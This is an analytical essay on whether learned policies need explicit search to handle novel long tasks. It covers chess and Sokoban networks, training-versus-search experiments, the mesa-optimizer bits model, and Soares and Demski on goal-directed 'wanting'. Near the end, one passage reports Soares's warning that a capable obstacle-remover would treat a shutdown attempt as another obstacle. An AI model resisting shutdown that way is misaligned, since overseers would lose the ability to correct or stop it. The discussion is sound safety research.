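To tell whether a failing agent lacks search or practice, researchers need an experiment that varies training and search separately and tests every combination on the same tasks.

### A test with four cells

Researchers could train one policy on separate skills and a second on those skills plus longer tasks or feedback on its own attempts. They could then run each policy with and without search.

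| | Acting without search | Acting with search |
|---|---|---|
| Training on separate skills only | Base policy | Search alone |
| Training that adds long tasks or the policy's own attempts | Training alone | Training and search |

All four versions of the policy would attempt the same novel compositions. If training alone is enough, the tasks don't require added search when the policy acts. If training alone keeps failing as the data grow and search alone succeeds, the base policy lacked search. Training and search might also each work equally well alone, or work only together.

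The longer training tasks must combine skills differently from the test tasks, or the test combinations are no longer new to the policies in the bottom row. The search must also predict outcomes with a model learned from the same data, so that it has no extra information. No study below meets both conditions in all four cells.

### Chess without search code

The strongest chess programs search through possible continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a neural network could play without search after learning from such a program. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken one engine 8,864 days to compute.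 They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which the paper calls grandmaster level. A player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's should take about 91% of the points. The network's rating against other programs on the site was only 2299, so the 2895 rating depends heavily on the opponents.

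The network could not have achieved this result by memorizing positions, because nearly every game soon reaches a new one. Only 1.33% of the test's puzzle positions appeared in the training data, yet the network found the whole solution to 95.4% of the puzzles. As with the planner that taught Mario, the search took place before the policy acted. The training data also had an advantage over ordinary expert demonstrations. People blunder, so their games contain many positions that a strong engine would never reach, and Stockfish supplied the right answer for each.

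This network predicts a value for each legal move and picks the highest, which amounts to a search one move deep. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, another engine, is a clearer example of play without search because it gives a probability to every move in a single pass. Leela and its predecessor AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. Ruoss and colleagues tested both engines with and without that search in a tournament. The tournament ratings use a different scale from the Lichess ratings, which come from games against people.

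| System | Rating without tree search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without tree search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | not tested | 95.4% | not tested |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | not applicable | 2711 | not applicable | 99.8% |

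Searching with 400 simulations per move raised Leela's rating by 566 Elo points. By the Elo formula, Leela with search should score about 96% against its policy network alone. The network trained on Stockfish is rated 412 points below Stockfish and should score about 9% against it. Training therefore replaced much of the search, but not all.

Later networks have not closed the gap, as far as published ratings show. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, as grandmaster-level without search. BT4 won all five of the paper's own games, but they are a weak test of that claim because the only opponent was a person rated above 2100, well below grandmaster level. Engines that search still top the computer rating list. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and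 3444 for Leela, which can't be compared with the 2895 from Lichess because the scales differ.

These experiments fill only the bottom row of the test, where a fully trained network plays with and without search. The top row is empty because nobody trained the networks on fragments of chess and then tested them on whole games. The test positions were new but came from the same kind of play as the training data.

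### Positions that training left out

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with the same number of parameters as the one above, but used behavioral cloning to teach it to name Stockfish's best move directly. They removed from the training data every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where a player had two bishops on squares of the same color. The removed positions made up less than 0.5% of the data. The test also included games that begin with the back-row pieces shuffled, and artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks.

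| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one color | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting rows | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network almost always moved legally, but its moves were usually worse. Part of the drop comes from measuring moves against Stockfish's ranking. With three queens on the board, dozens of moves may win, so departing from that ranking does little harm. The difference was small in puzzles with only one good move, where the network solved 54.7% of the kinds removed from training and 58.8% of the familiar ones. The measure is a less convincing explanation for the drop on crowded boards.

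In full games from shuffled starting rows, the network tested by Mészáros and colleagues was weaker than engines that search explicitly. Those engines are different systems with their own knowledge, including the exact rules of the game, so their lead reflects more than search. Retraining the network with the removed positions restored would show how much the missing data matters without search. Running a tree search over the original network would show how much search adds, although a search that used the exact rules would still have more information than the network.

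### Look-ahead inside a network

The chess networks run no search code, but that does not prove they are reactive. A neural network's code specifies only rounds of multiplication and addition. The weights determine what those operations compute, and training might have set them to work out future moves.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined Leela's policy network without tree search and found that it looks ahead in certain positions. Researchers can study this with activation patching, by copying internal values from a run on one position into a run on a slightly altered position and checking whether the chosen move changes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used a version of Leela that sees only the current board, because positions are easier to alter when there is no game history to keep consistent.

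A network can also look ahead without using the result to choose its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that habits learned from the training data can override look-ahead in Leela, and suggests that the same may happen in networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Finding look-ahead inside a policy therefore doesn't show that the policy's good moves depend on it.

The number of layers also limits how much a network can compute in a single pass. Leela's network has 15 layers, so it can do only 15 rounds of computation before it produces its output, however long the winning line is. A recurrent network can continue a computation for longer because it carries its internal state from one time step to the next.

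*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how one such network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. One careless push can trap a box and ruin the level many moves later. The network learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels, and had no built-in planning algorithm.

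The network stores its plans as grids of numbers, with separate grids for different directions. A high number on a square in the "right" grid means the network will push a box on that square to the right. Learned weights extend the planned paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so another route can replace them. This resembles backtracking in an ordinary search program.

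In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues report experiments that disabled parts of the network's planning process. Removing the negative numbers made the network ignore a wall, and removing the weights through which competing directions suppress each other left it unable to settle on a plan. The player also tended to walk in circles before the first push, and the network solved more levels when the researchers gave it extra time on the opening position. These results show that the computation affects the network's choices, which is stronger evidence of planning than finding a plan inside the network, since that plan could be a by-product.

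The slides call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that itself optimizes. There is good evidence that the network forms plans and has learned a model of what each push does, but the evidence that it has an objective is weaker. The slides identify only "sort of a value function", in which directions compete at each square, and this is not obviously the same as scoring whole plans against a goal. Still, the network grows alternative routes, discards blocked ones and selects among the rest, which comes close to search even though its code contains no search procedure.

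The same uncertainty applies to the chess results, which show that a network can play very well without a search program attached, but not how much the network searches internally. The Sokoban experiment runs one trained network with more and less computing time, so it provides results for only the bottom row of the test.

### Search added to a fully trained policy

More training does not always remove the benefit of search. In *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies*, Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues (2025) chose 17 tasks that existing methods did badly on. In 13 of them, teams of robots fetch packages in a warehouse without colliding. The other four are battles in the video game StarCraft and puzzles about routing wires on a circuit board. The researchers first trained their policies until performance stopped improving.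 In 14 of the 17 tasks, the best policy's single attempts still scored below 70% of the normalized maximum.

They then allowed 30 seconds per problem on one graphics processor, with up to 64 attempts in parallel, and kept the best solution. They compared four ways of using the time:

- sampling many different attempts from the policy;
- a tree search that tries the policy's most likely actions, simulates the rest of the task after each, and continues from the best;
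- further training on the problem at hand, which adjusts the policy's weights between attempts;
- COMPASS, which trains a whole family of related policies in advance and looks for the member that does best on the problem.

The best strategy improved on the best single attempt in every task, by between 9.5% and 126%. The average gain was 45%, and half the tasks gained 36% or less. COMPASS did best overall. Performance kept rising with more time or computing power, within budgets of up to 300 seconds and 256 parallel attempts.

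This is good evidence that comparing attempts can find solutions that a converged policy misses in one attempt. It is weaker evidence about search alone, because COMPASS needs an extra phase of training that the single-attempt policies did not get. Plain sampling needs no such phase, and 30 seconds of it improved performance by 37% on Craftax, a separate single-player test.

The strategies also relied on exact scores and unlimited restarts. A railway company can simulate hundreds of timetables and use the best one, but a robot can't undo dropping an egg. Each simulated attempt shows how well a set of actions works on that specific problem, so the gains come from this feedback as well as from comparing attempts.

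The experiments fill the bottom row, subject to the qualification about COMPASS. The test problems came from the same family as the training problems, and Chalumeau and colleagues leave unfamiliar kinds of problem to future work. Search may help more on those because the policy is worse there, or it may help less because none of the policy's suggested attempts are any good.

### Longer examples and written reasoning

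*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) varied both the training tasks and the computation at run time. The researchers trained small language models of about 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Each model learned to craft items in three artificial worlds based on alchemy, livestock farming and electronics. A task supplied some materials, including a few useless ones, and asked for a target item. The prompt didn't include the recipes, so the model had to learn them in training. The model had up to 20 turns, and after each one it saw what it had made.

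Short tasks needed one to five crafting steps, middle-length tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. A task counted as solved if a model completed it in at least one of eight attempts (pass@8). Models trained only on short tasks solved 93% of short tasks, 0.83% of middle-length tasks and no long tasks. They had learned the individual recipes but could not chain enough of them together.

Adding 5% of the middle-length training tasks raised pass@8 on such tasks from 0.83% to 51.88%. Long tasks needed more data. Models trained on all the short and middle-length data solved 2.71% of them. Adding 5% of the long tasks raised this to 11.46%, and adding half raised it to 78.54%.

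All of these models wrote out their reasoning before each action. Men and colleagues also trained a version on tasks of every length that output only the action. On long tasks, written reasoning improved pass@8 by 42.9 points. These experiments fill three cells for long tasks, if written reasoning counts as a substitute for search.

| Training tasks | Action only | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
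| Short only | not tested | 0% |
| All lengths | about 29% | about 72% |

The bottom row suggests that the policy lacked computation, and the right-hand column suggests that it lacked data. For these models, reasoning didn't help on long tasks without longer examples, and models trained on the full set of examples but without reasoning solved under a third of the long tasks. The empty cell matters less than usual, because a model without reasoning would probably not score much above zero there. But for several reasons, the table isn't a clean comparison of search and data.

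The test used new combinations of item names but the same recipes and target items as the training data. The dataset's counts imply that each world had only 46 different middle-length plans and 19 long ones, which recurred hundreds of times with different names. Five percent of the middle-length data would then include about 15 examples of each plan. The jump to 51.88% may therefore come from having seen the same chains of recipes in training, so it is not good evidence that the model learned to form new ones. Success stayed near zero when the chains were new, as with long tasks after training on short and middle-length ones.

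It is also unclear whether the written reasoning is a search. Men and colleagues describe it as a depth-first search over imagined states. In their example, the model names the target, recalls its recipe, identifies a missing ingredient, and repeats the process for that ingredient until it reaches something it has. This is a long computation with an orderly plan, but the example never compares different ways of making the target. The written reasoning also provides more information in training than actions alone, because it shows which recipe justified each step. The 42.9 points therefore reflect both more informative training data and more computation at run time. Training a model on the written reasoning but requiring it to act without writing any would separate the two effects.

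The results also seem to vary considerably between training runs. Adding 5% of the long tasks cut the average success rate on middle-length tasks from 88% to 42%, and adding half of the long tasks brought it back to 88%. Nothing about long tasks explains this drop and recovery, so the exact size of any one effect is uncertain.

The study separately tested training on the model's own attempts, using on-policy distillation. When half of the solution styles in the original data were poor, such as choosing materials without reasoning, the student averaged 0.9% success on long tasks. Distillation on short alchemy tasks raised this to 11.9%, and the gains extended to the other two worlds. Students that had learned only from good solutions did not improve. Feedback on its own attempts thus taught the student to prefer good habits it already had, but it had to learn the chains of recipes from examples.

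Reinforcement learning with a single score at the end of each attempt did worse when poor solutions were common. When two-thirds of the styles in the data were poor, practice on long tasks left success on those tasks at zero, presumably because almost no attempt earned a reward. Distillation raised the success rate to 5.3%.

Teaching a model to predict its environment can also reduce its performance. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) trained language-model agents on records of earlier work, including tool output. When the models had to predict that output as well as their own actions, their success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, fell by about 10 points. The paper suggests that long file listings and error logs used up capacity that the models needed for choosing actions. Unlike a recipe world, a software project is too large to predict completely.

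### A path that next-token training fails to teach

Some failures on tasks that require look-ahead are not caused by too few examples or by accumulated mistakes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave language models a star-shaped map with several arms that meet at a center. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the center and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the center to the goal.

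Only the first step is hard, because the model has to work out at the center which arm leads to the goal. After that, it can follow the arm. In ordinary training, the model predicts each step with the correct earlier steps in view. It soon learns to find the next connected point in the list, which gives the right answer everywhere except at the center. Once it has this shortcut, it learns nothing more about the goal from the later steps. It has to learn the whole look-ahead from the first step alone, which the models failed to do.

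A model in this position picks an arm at random and follows it to the end without a mistake, but the arm is usually the wrong one. With five arms, it succeeds 20% of the time. If each arm has five points, the model still predicts 84% of the points correctly during training, because it gets the last four right every time and the first one right 20% of the time.

The error rate here doesn't grow along the path, and the model isn't reacting to its own mistakes, unlike the models that got more sums wrong after seeing wrong sums. From outside, the failure could still look like compounding error, because one wrong step makes the rest of the path wrong. Expert corrections would probably not help, because the center is already in the training data with the correct label and there is no way back from a wrong arm.

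Bachmann and Nagarajan got models to solve the task by changing what they had to predict. In one version, the models wrote the path backward from the goal, so that every step followed a single connection. In another, which worked in some settings, they predicted several steps at once without seeing the correct earlier ones, which removed the shortcut. The crafting models' written reasoning also starts from the target and works back to the available materials, which may be part of why it helped.

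The path-finding task is a problem for both diagnoses. Its first step requires look-ahead, which fits the novelty argument, but the same kind of network can learn the task if it is trained differently. In the four-cell test, a researcher who only added more ordinary examples would see training alone fail and might wrongly conclude that the policy needs a search program.

### Errors in the model that a search relies on

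A search needs predictions of what each action will lead to. If those predictions come from a learned model, the model's errors can compound much like a policy's.

Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned model. Suppose $\hat f$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for a single step, and $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart after the same action. Start both from the same state and apply the same actions. The gap between the predicted state $\hat s_k$ and the true state $s_k$ then satisfies

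$$\|\hat s_{k+1}-s_{k+1}\| \le \|\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(\hat s_k,a_k)\| + \|f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(s_k,a_k)\| \le \varepsilon + L\,\|\hat s_k-s_k\|.$$

This is the same recursion as for a drifting robot, so the gap after $k$ steps is at most $\varepsilon(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})$, which grows exponentially if $L$ is above 1. The bound also requires the model to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ in the states it predicts. If those states differ from its training data, the model is subject to the same covariate shift as a cloned policy, and $\varepsilon$ may grow.

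Suppose these errors change the predicted total reward of each plan by at most $\Delta$. The plan with the highest prediction can then be worse than the best plan by up to $2\Delta$, because the prediction may be $\Delta$ too high for the chosen plan and $\Delta$ too low for the best one. For example, if one route is three minutes faster than another, the search will pick it when each prediction is off by at most one minute, but may not when predictions can be off by five. Considering more plans doesn't reduce this risk and can increase it, since a larger set is more likely to include a plan whose reward the model greatly overestimates.

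Planners often keep these errors small by searching only a short way ahead, as model predictive control does, but the search then leaves out the distant consequences it was meant to account for.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEUBAY, a method that simulates much further ahead. It trains a group of models on a fixed set of recorded data and lets a policy practice in runs simulated by those models. Each simulated run starts from a recorded state and stops when the models' predictions disagree too much, a sign that the run has reached unfamiliar states. Layer normalization, a standard way to keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range, also slows the growth of errors. Simulated runs typically lasted 64 to 512 steps.

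Such long runs accumulate error, but they also reduce overestimation of future rewards. A policy that practices in short runs relies on an estimate of the value of everything after the run ends, and these estimates tend to be too high. If each later reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. In the experiments, versions with short runs failed because they badly overestimated values. Across 33 datasets, mostly from simulated control tasks, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading methods, which penalize unfamiliar actions, and it set new records on seven.

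Ni and colleagues' method looks far ahead only during training. The finished policy acts from its memory of what has happened so far, without simulating future runs, so the method belongs in the training-alone cell. A planner that searches at run time could also use the method's stopping rule. On a novel composition, though, the models' predictions would probably start to differ where the familiar parts join, and the search would have to stop there.

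## What the failures imply for the argument from novelty

A search loses much of its advantage over a reactive policy if it has to stop where familiar skills meet. The argument from novelty depends on that advantage, and Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of where it comes from.

### Bits of training and bits of search

One bit of optimization halves the set of candidates still under consideration, so ten bits narrow about 1,000 candidates to one. Any given level of performance may take some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these in advance by tuning the policy's responses, or the policy can supply them by searching for a good action when it acts.

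Suppose an environment has $N$ different task instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. The model has four more terms:

- $P$ is the number of bits that training supplies, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the number of bits of search that the trained policy applies to the instance it faces.
- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that training must spend to produce a policy capable of that much search.
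- $(P - f(x))/N$ is the tuning each instance gets, because training has to spread its remaining bits over all $N$ instances.

The policy doesn't have to spread its search in this way, since it can direct all $x$ bits at the current instance. If training chooses $x$ to give each instance as many bits as possible, then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Each instance gains a full bit from one more bit of search, but only $1/N$ of a bit from one more bit of tuning. Training for more search is therefore worthwhile until the next bit of search would require $N$ bits of training.

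The paper gives no numbers, so this illustration uses $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$. The total is largest where its derivative, $1 - 20x/N$, is zero, which gives $x^* = N/20$. Training can use at most 1,000 bits for search, so $x$ can be at most 10, a limit it reaches at $N = 200$.

| Instances $N$ | Best $x$ | Tuning per instance | Total bits per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
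| 2 | 0.1 | 499.95 | 500.05 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two instances, but with 1,000, a policy that searches has ten times as many bits for each instance as one that doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Plants' responses were tuned directly by evolution and so had to be simple, while animals with nervous systems can work out some of their behavior as situations arise.

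The novelty argument applies this reasoning to long tasks. If every possible sequence of actions counts as a separate instance, $N$ is enormous, so nearly any task favors as much search as training can produce.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general method for finding paths through mazes is shorter than a list of every turn through a long maze. Training that strongly favors short programs might therefore produce such a method even with only one maze to train on.

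### Instances that share skills

$N$ counts instances, not sequences. The walker on the icy grid could take about $10^{30}$ different routes in 50 steps, but one table of arrows covers them all, so in the model $N$ is 1 and the best $x$ is 0.05. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that $N$ is somewhat vague because an environment can be divided into instances in several ways.

Completely distinct policies are also rare in practice. Suppose 200 household tasks reuse the same 10 skills, such as grasping a handle or putting down a cup. If we count skills instead of tasks, the best $x$ falls from 10 to 0.5, and each skill gets nearly 100 bits of tuning. Replacing 200 with 10 is an illustration, not part of the original model, and it assumes that a policy with well-tuned skills can also combine them.

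Combining skills may need training of its own. Ten skills form 90 ordered pairs if no skill follows itself. If every pair needed its own tuning, there would be 100 things to learn, including the skills themselves, and the best $x$ would be 5. If every ordered sequence of three different skills also needed its own tuning, there would be 820 things to learn, and the best $x$ would be back at its limit of 10. The best amount of search for the same 200 tasks can therefore be almost none or a great deal, depending on how much the right way to perform one skill varies with the others.

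The model also assumes that the amount of training needed to learn to search, $f(x)$, doesn't depend on $N$. Hubinger and colleagues defend this by arguing that optimization is a general method that looks much the same in every environment, though they grant that $f(x)$ won't be completely independent of $N$. But a search also needs predictions, and an environment with more kinds of instances may take more training to predict. Suppose each bit of search needs an extra half bit of training per instance, so that $f(x) = 10x^2 + 0.5Nx$. The best $x$ is then $N/40$, half as much as before. If each bit of search needs at least one extra bit of training per instance, the best $x$ is zero.

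### Whether training would produce a search

Even if a searching policy would perform best, training might not find it. Neural networks learn through small adjustments that each improve performance a little. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may not help at all until much of it is in place, which makes it hard to learn this way. They also expect a penalty on running time to discourage search, since the policy could learn useful rules of thumb during training instead of searching each time it runs.

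*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from 2022, extends the point about running time. Programmers like short programs because their own time is scarce, and the shortest program for a problem is often a search with a simple objective. An extreme example is a program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, instead adjusts a computation of fixed size. A network that uses its limited steps and memory to compare candidates has less left for a better set of direct responses. The post concludes that the maze argument is much weaker for such networks, because their training does little to favor short programs.

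The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where direct responses may have no advantage. The Sokoban network learned to extend and discard possible paths, which suggests that the exception is real. The premise that a network does a fixed amount of computation is also less true of current language models than it was of most networks in 2022. A model that writes out its reasoning can use more computation on a hard problem, and reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so. The objection therefore shows only that training does not have to favor search.

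Part of the dispute is about what counts as search. In the post, search is a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. John Wentworth, replying in the comments, used the word for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He noted that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and evaluate few complete solutions. By his definition, a system that can solve many kinds of new problems must search, almost trivially. But this doesn't imply that the system compares possible futures, which is the claim at issue here.

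### Steering around obstacles

Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, argues that in a large and surprising world, something will keep going wrong with any long plan. His argument does not rely on counting sequences. A system that switched to a different target after every setback would rarely reach its original one, so a successful system must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this behavior wanting. He writes that nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

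Soares says it is hard to imagine a skilled long-term planner that doesn't contain "reasonably strong optimization", though he does not claim that such a system feels desire. His statement is about a system that already makes and revises plans, so it can't show that success on long tasks requires planning.

Some behavioral evidence supports the link. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of agents' persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench. The paper calls its results preliminary. More capable models might do better on both tests for some other reason, and the correlation doesn't show how the agents adapt.

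A system can steer toward an outcome without comparing ways to get there. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) separates two things that people call optimization. Selection tries many options, evaluates them and returns one. Control follows a single path and corrects it along the way. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heat when a room is too cold. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats, because they achieve complicated goals without any apparent representation of a target. He suspects that a guided missile can use a simple model of where its target is and still compute its course from formulas.

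Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer includes selection but not control. The kart's policy after DAgger was a controller. It corrected the kart's errors using only a weighted sum of pixel colors, so in Soares's sense it had a very limited kind of want.

Controllers can handle some obstacles that nobody foresaw. A thermostat will warm a room whether someone left a window open or a pipe burst, because it detects a low temperature and responds with heat. If the boiler breaks, though, the thermostat has no useful response. Learned feedback is therefore enough when an obstacle causes a familiar kind of deviation and a familiar action reduces it. A large policy may have thousands of such responses, including general ones like trying another route. It has more trouble when the remedy is new, as it would be for the blender, which would learn nothing about crawling to a pantry from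 blending fruit.

Demski also points out that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put search inside it, as chess programs do. Since then, some chess networks have played well without search code, which weakens this point as an argument that search is necessary, although some of these networks look ahead internally.

### Replies to Soares

Several commenters objected that Soares's sense of wanting is too weak for the conclusions people draw from it. A language model can already suggest ways around obstacles to a user's goal, and it will pursue a different goal if the user changes the prompt. Arguments about AI risk usually concern goals that people can't control this way. One commenter found Soares's argument more convincing for plans that surprises can interrupt than for design work.

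Another commenter defended the post by quoting an earlier comment by Soares, who had argued that nobody can write out a complete plan for a research project in advance. The plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, and a surprising result might change how the researchers think about the whole problem. A system that interprets each result as it arrives doesn't need those branches. This is a good argument against fixed plans, but a reactive policy also responds to each new observation. The argument favors search over such a policy only when a result is so unusual that no learned response fits it.

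In a December 2024 review of So8res's post, Steven Byrnes agreed that skill at long tasks and goal-directed behavior go together, but said the post left out the main reasons for hope. For example, an AI might want to finish a long task but want even more to act with integrity. People could also stay involved in long tasks instead of leaving them to an AI.

Whether a system steers by search or by learned feedback affects what it might do when people intervene. Soares warns that a system good at removing obstacles of every kind would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. A system that relies on learned feedback might resist too, but probably only if the attempt resembled a disturbance it had learned to correct. Demski thinks such systems could still be badly misaligned, though not by explicitly planning to betray people. He is tentative because researchers did not yet understand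 learned optimizers well.

### What failure and success can show

The failures of cloned policies on long tasks are weak support for the novelty argument. Cloned policies react, but their failures don't show that a policy that succeeds must be doing something else, because it may also react and simply have learned from better data. The kart is a clear example, because its steering rule was too simple to contain a search either before or after the corrections. The Mario policy is a partial example, since it got most of the way through new stages but not to the end.

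The failures are weak evidence that a task needs search, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a task either needs search or only needs better data, and both are equally likely at first. If a cloned policy would fail 95% of the time when the task needs search and 90% of the time when it needs better data, a failure raises the probability that the task needs search from 50% to only 51%. If a reactive policy with corrections would then succeed 5% of the time when the task needs search and 60% of the time when it doesn't, a success lowers that probability from 51% to 8%.

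Success after more training doesn't always count against the novelty argument, which concerns compositions for which the policy had no examples. The new data may have covered the test tasks, as it probably did in the crafting experiments and certainly did when the robot system π0.7 learned the order of steps from a coach.

Training may also have taught the network to search, in which case its success would support the argument even though the programmers added no search code. This could happen in imitation learning too. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues points out that a system trained only to predict could become an optimizer if its data are diverse enough. A network that copies a planner might learn a large set of good responses, or something like the planner's method.

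To refute the argument, researchers would therefore need a policy that succeeds on compositions absent from its training without searching internally. Meeting both conditions is hard. A weighted sum of pixels certainly doesn't search, but such a simple policy will probably fail on difficult compositions. A large network may succeed, but researchers would then have to find out how it chooses its actions, as they partly did for Sokoban.

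Supporters of the argument also need to say in advance what they expect to find inside the network, such as values for several alternative plans, and accept that it weakens the argument if careful experiments find nothing of the kind. If they instead treat every success on a new task as proof of hidden search, no experiment could count against them.

### The version that survives

A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Some tasks lead to new states, or make familiar skills interact in new ways, so that none of the policy's learned responses fit. To succeed reliably at such tasks, a system has to work out what to do during the task, for example by searching.

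Suppose a robot has learned to open a kitchen drawer and to open the cupboard door below it, but never in the same task, and the open drawer blocks the door. The robot may perform both skills well and still fail to open the door, because neither set of demonstrations showed that the drawer must be closed first. A robot that looked ahead could notice the problem before opening the drawer. It could also be solved without looking ahead, if the robot had learned to clear whatever blocks a door and closed the drawer once the door got stuck.

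This version applies to short tasks as well as long ones. The kitchen task has only two steps but includes a new interaction, while a 5,000-step walk over the icy grid includes none. Length matters because a longer task gives new interactions more chances to occur. If 1% of transitions between skills are of a kind that training didn't cover, and they occur independently, a task with 10 transitions has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a task with 100 has a 63% chance. If broader training reduces the share of unfamiliar transitions to 0.1%, the chance for the longer task falls to about 10%, without any added search.

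A search may predict a new interaction correctly even when no learned response fits it, because knowledge of how objects behave can apply more widely than knowledge of what to do with them. A robot that has learned that solid objects block each other could predict the collision between the drawer and the door without having seen it. But a predictor trained only on separate demonstrations of the two skills might predict that the door will move freely.
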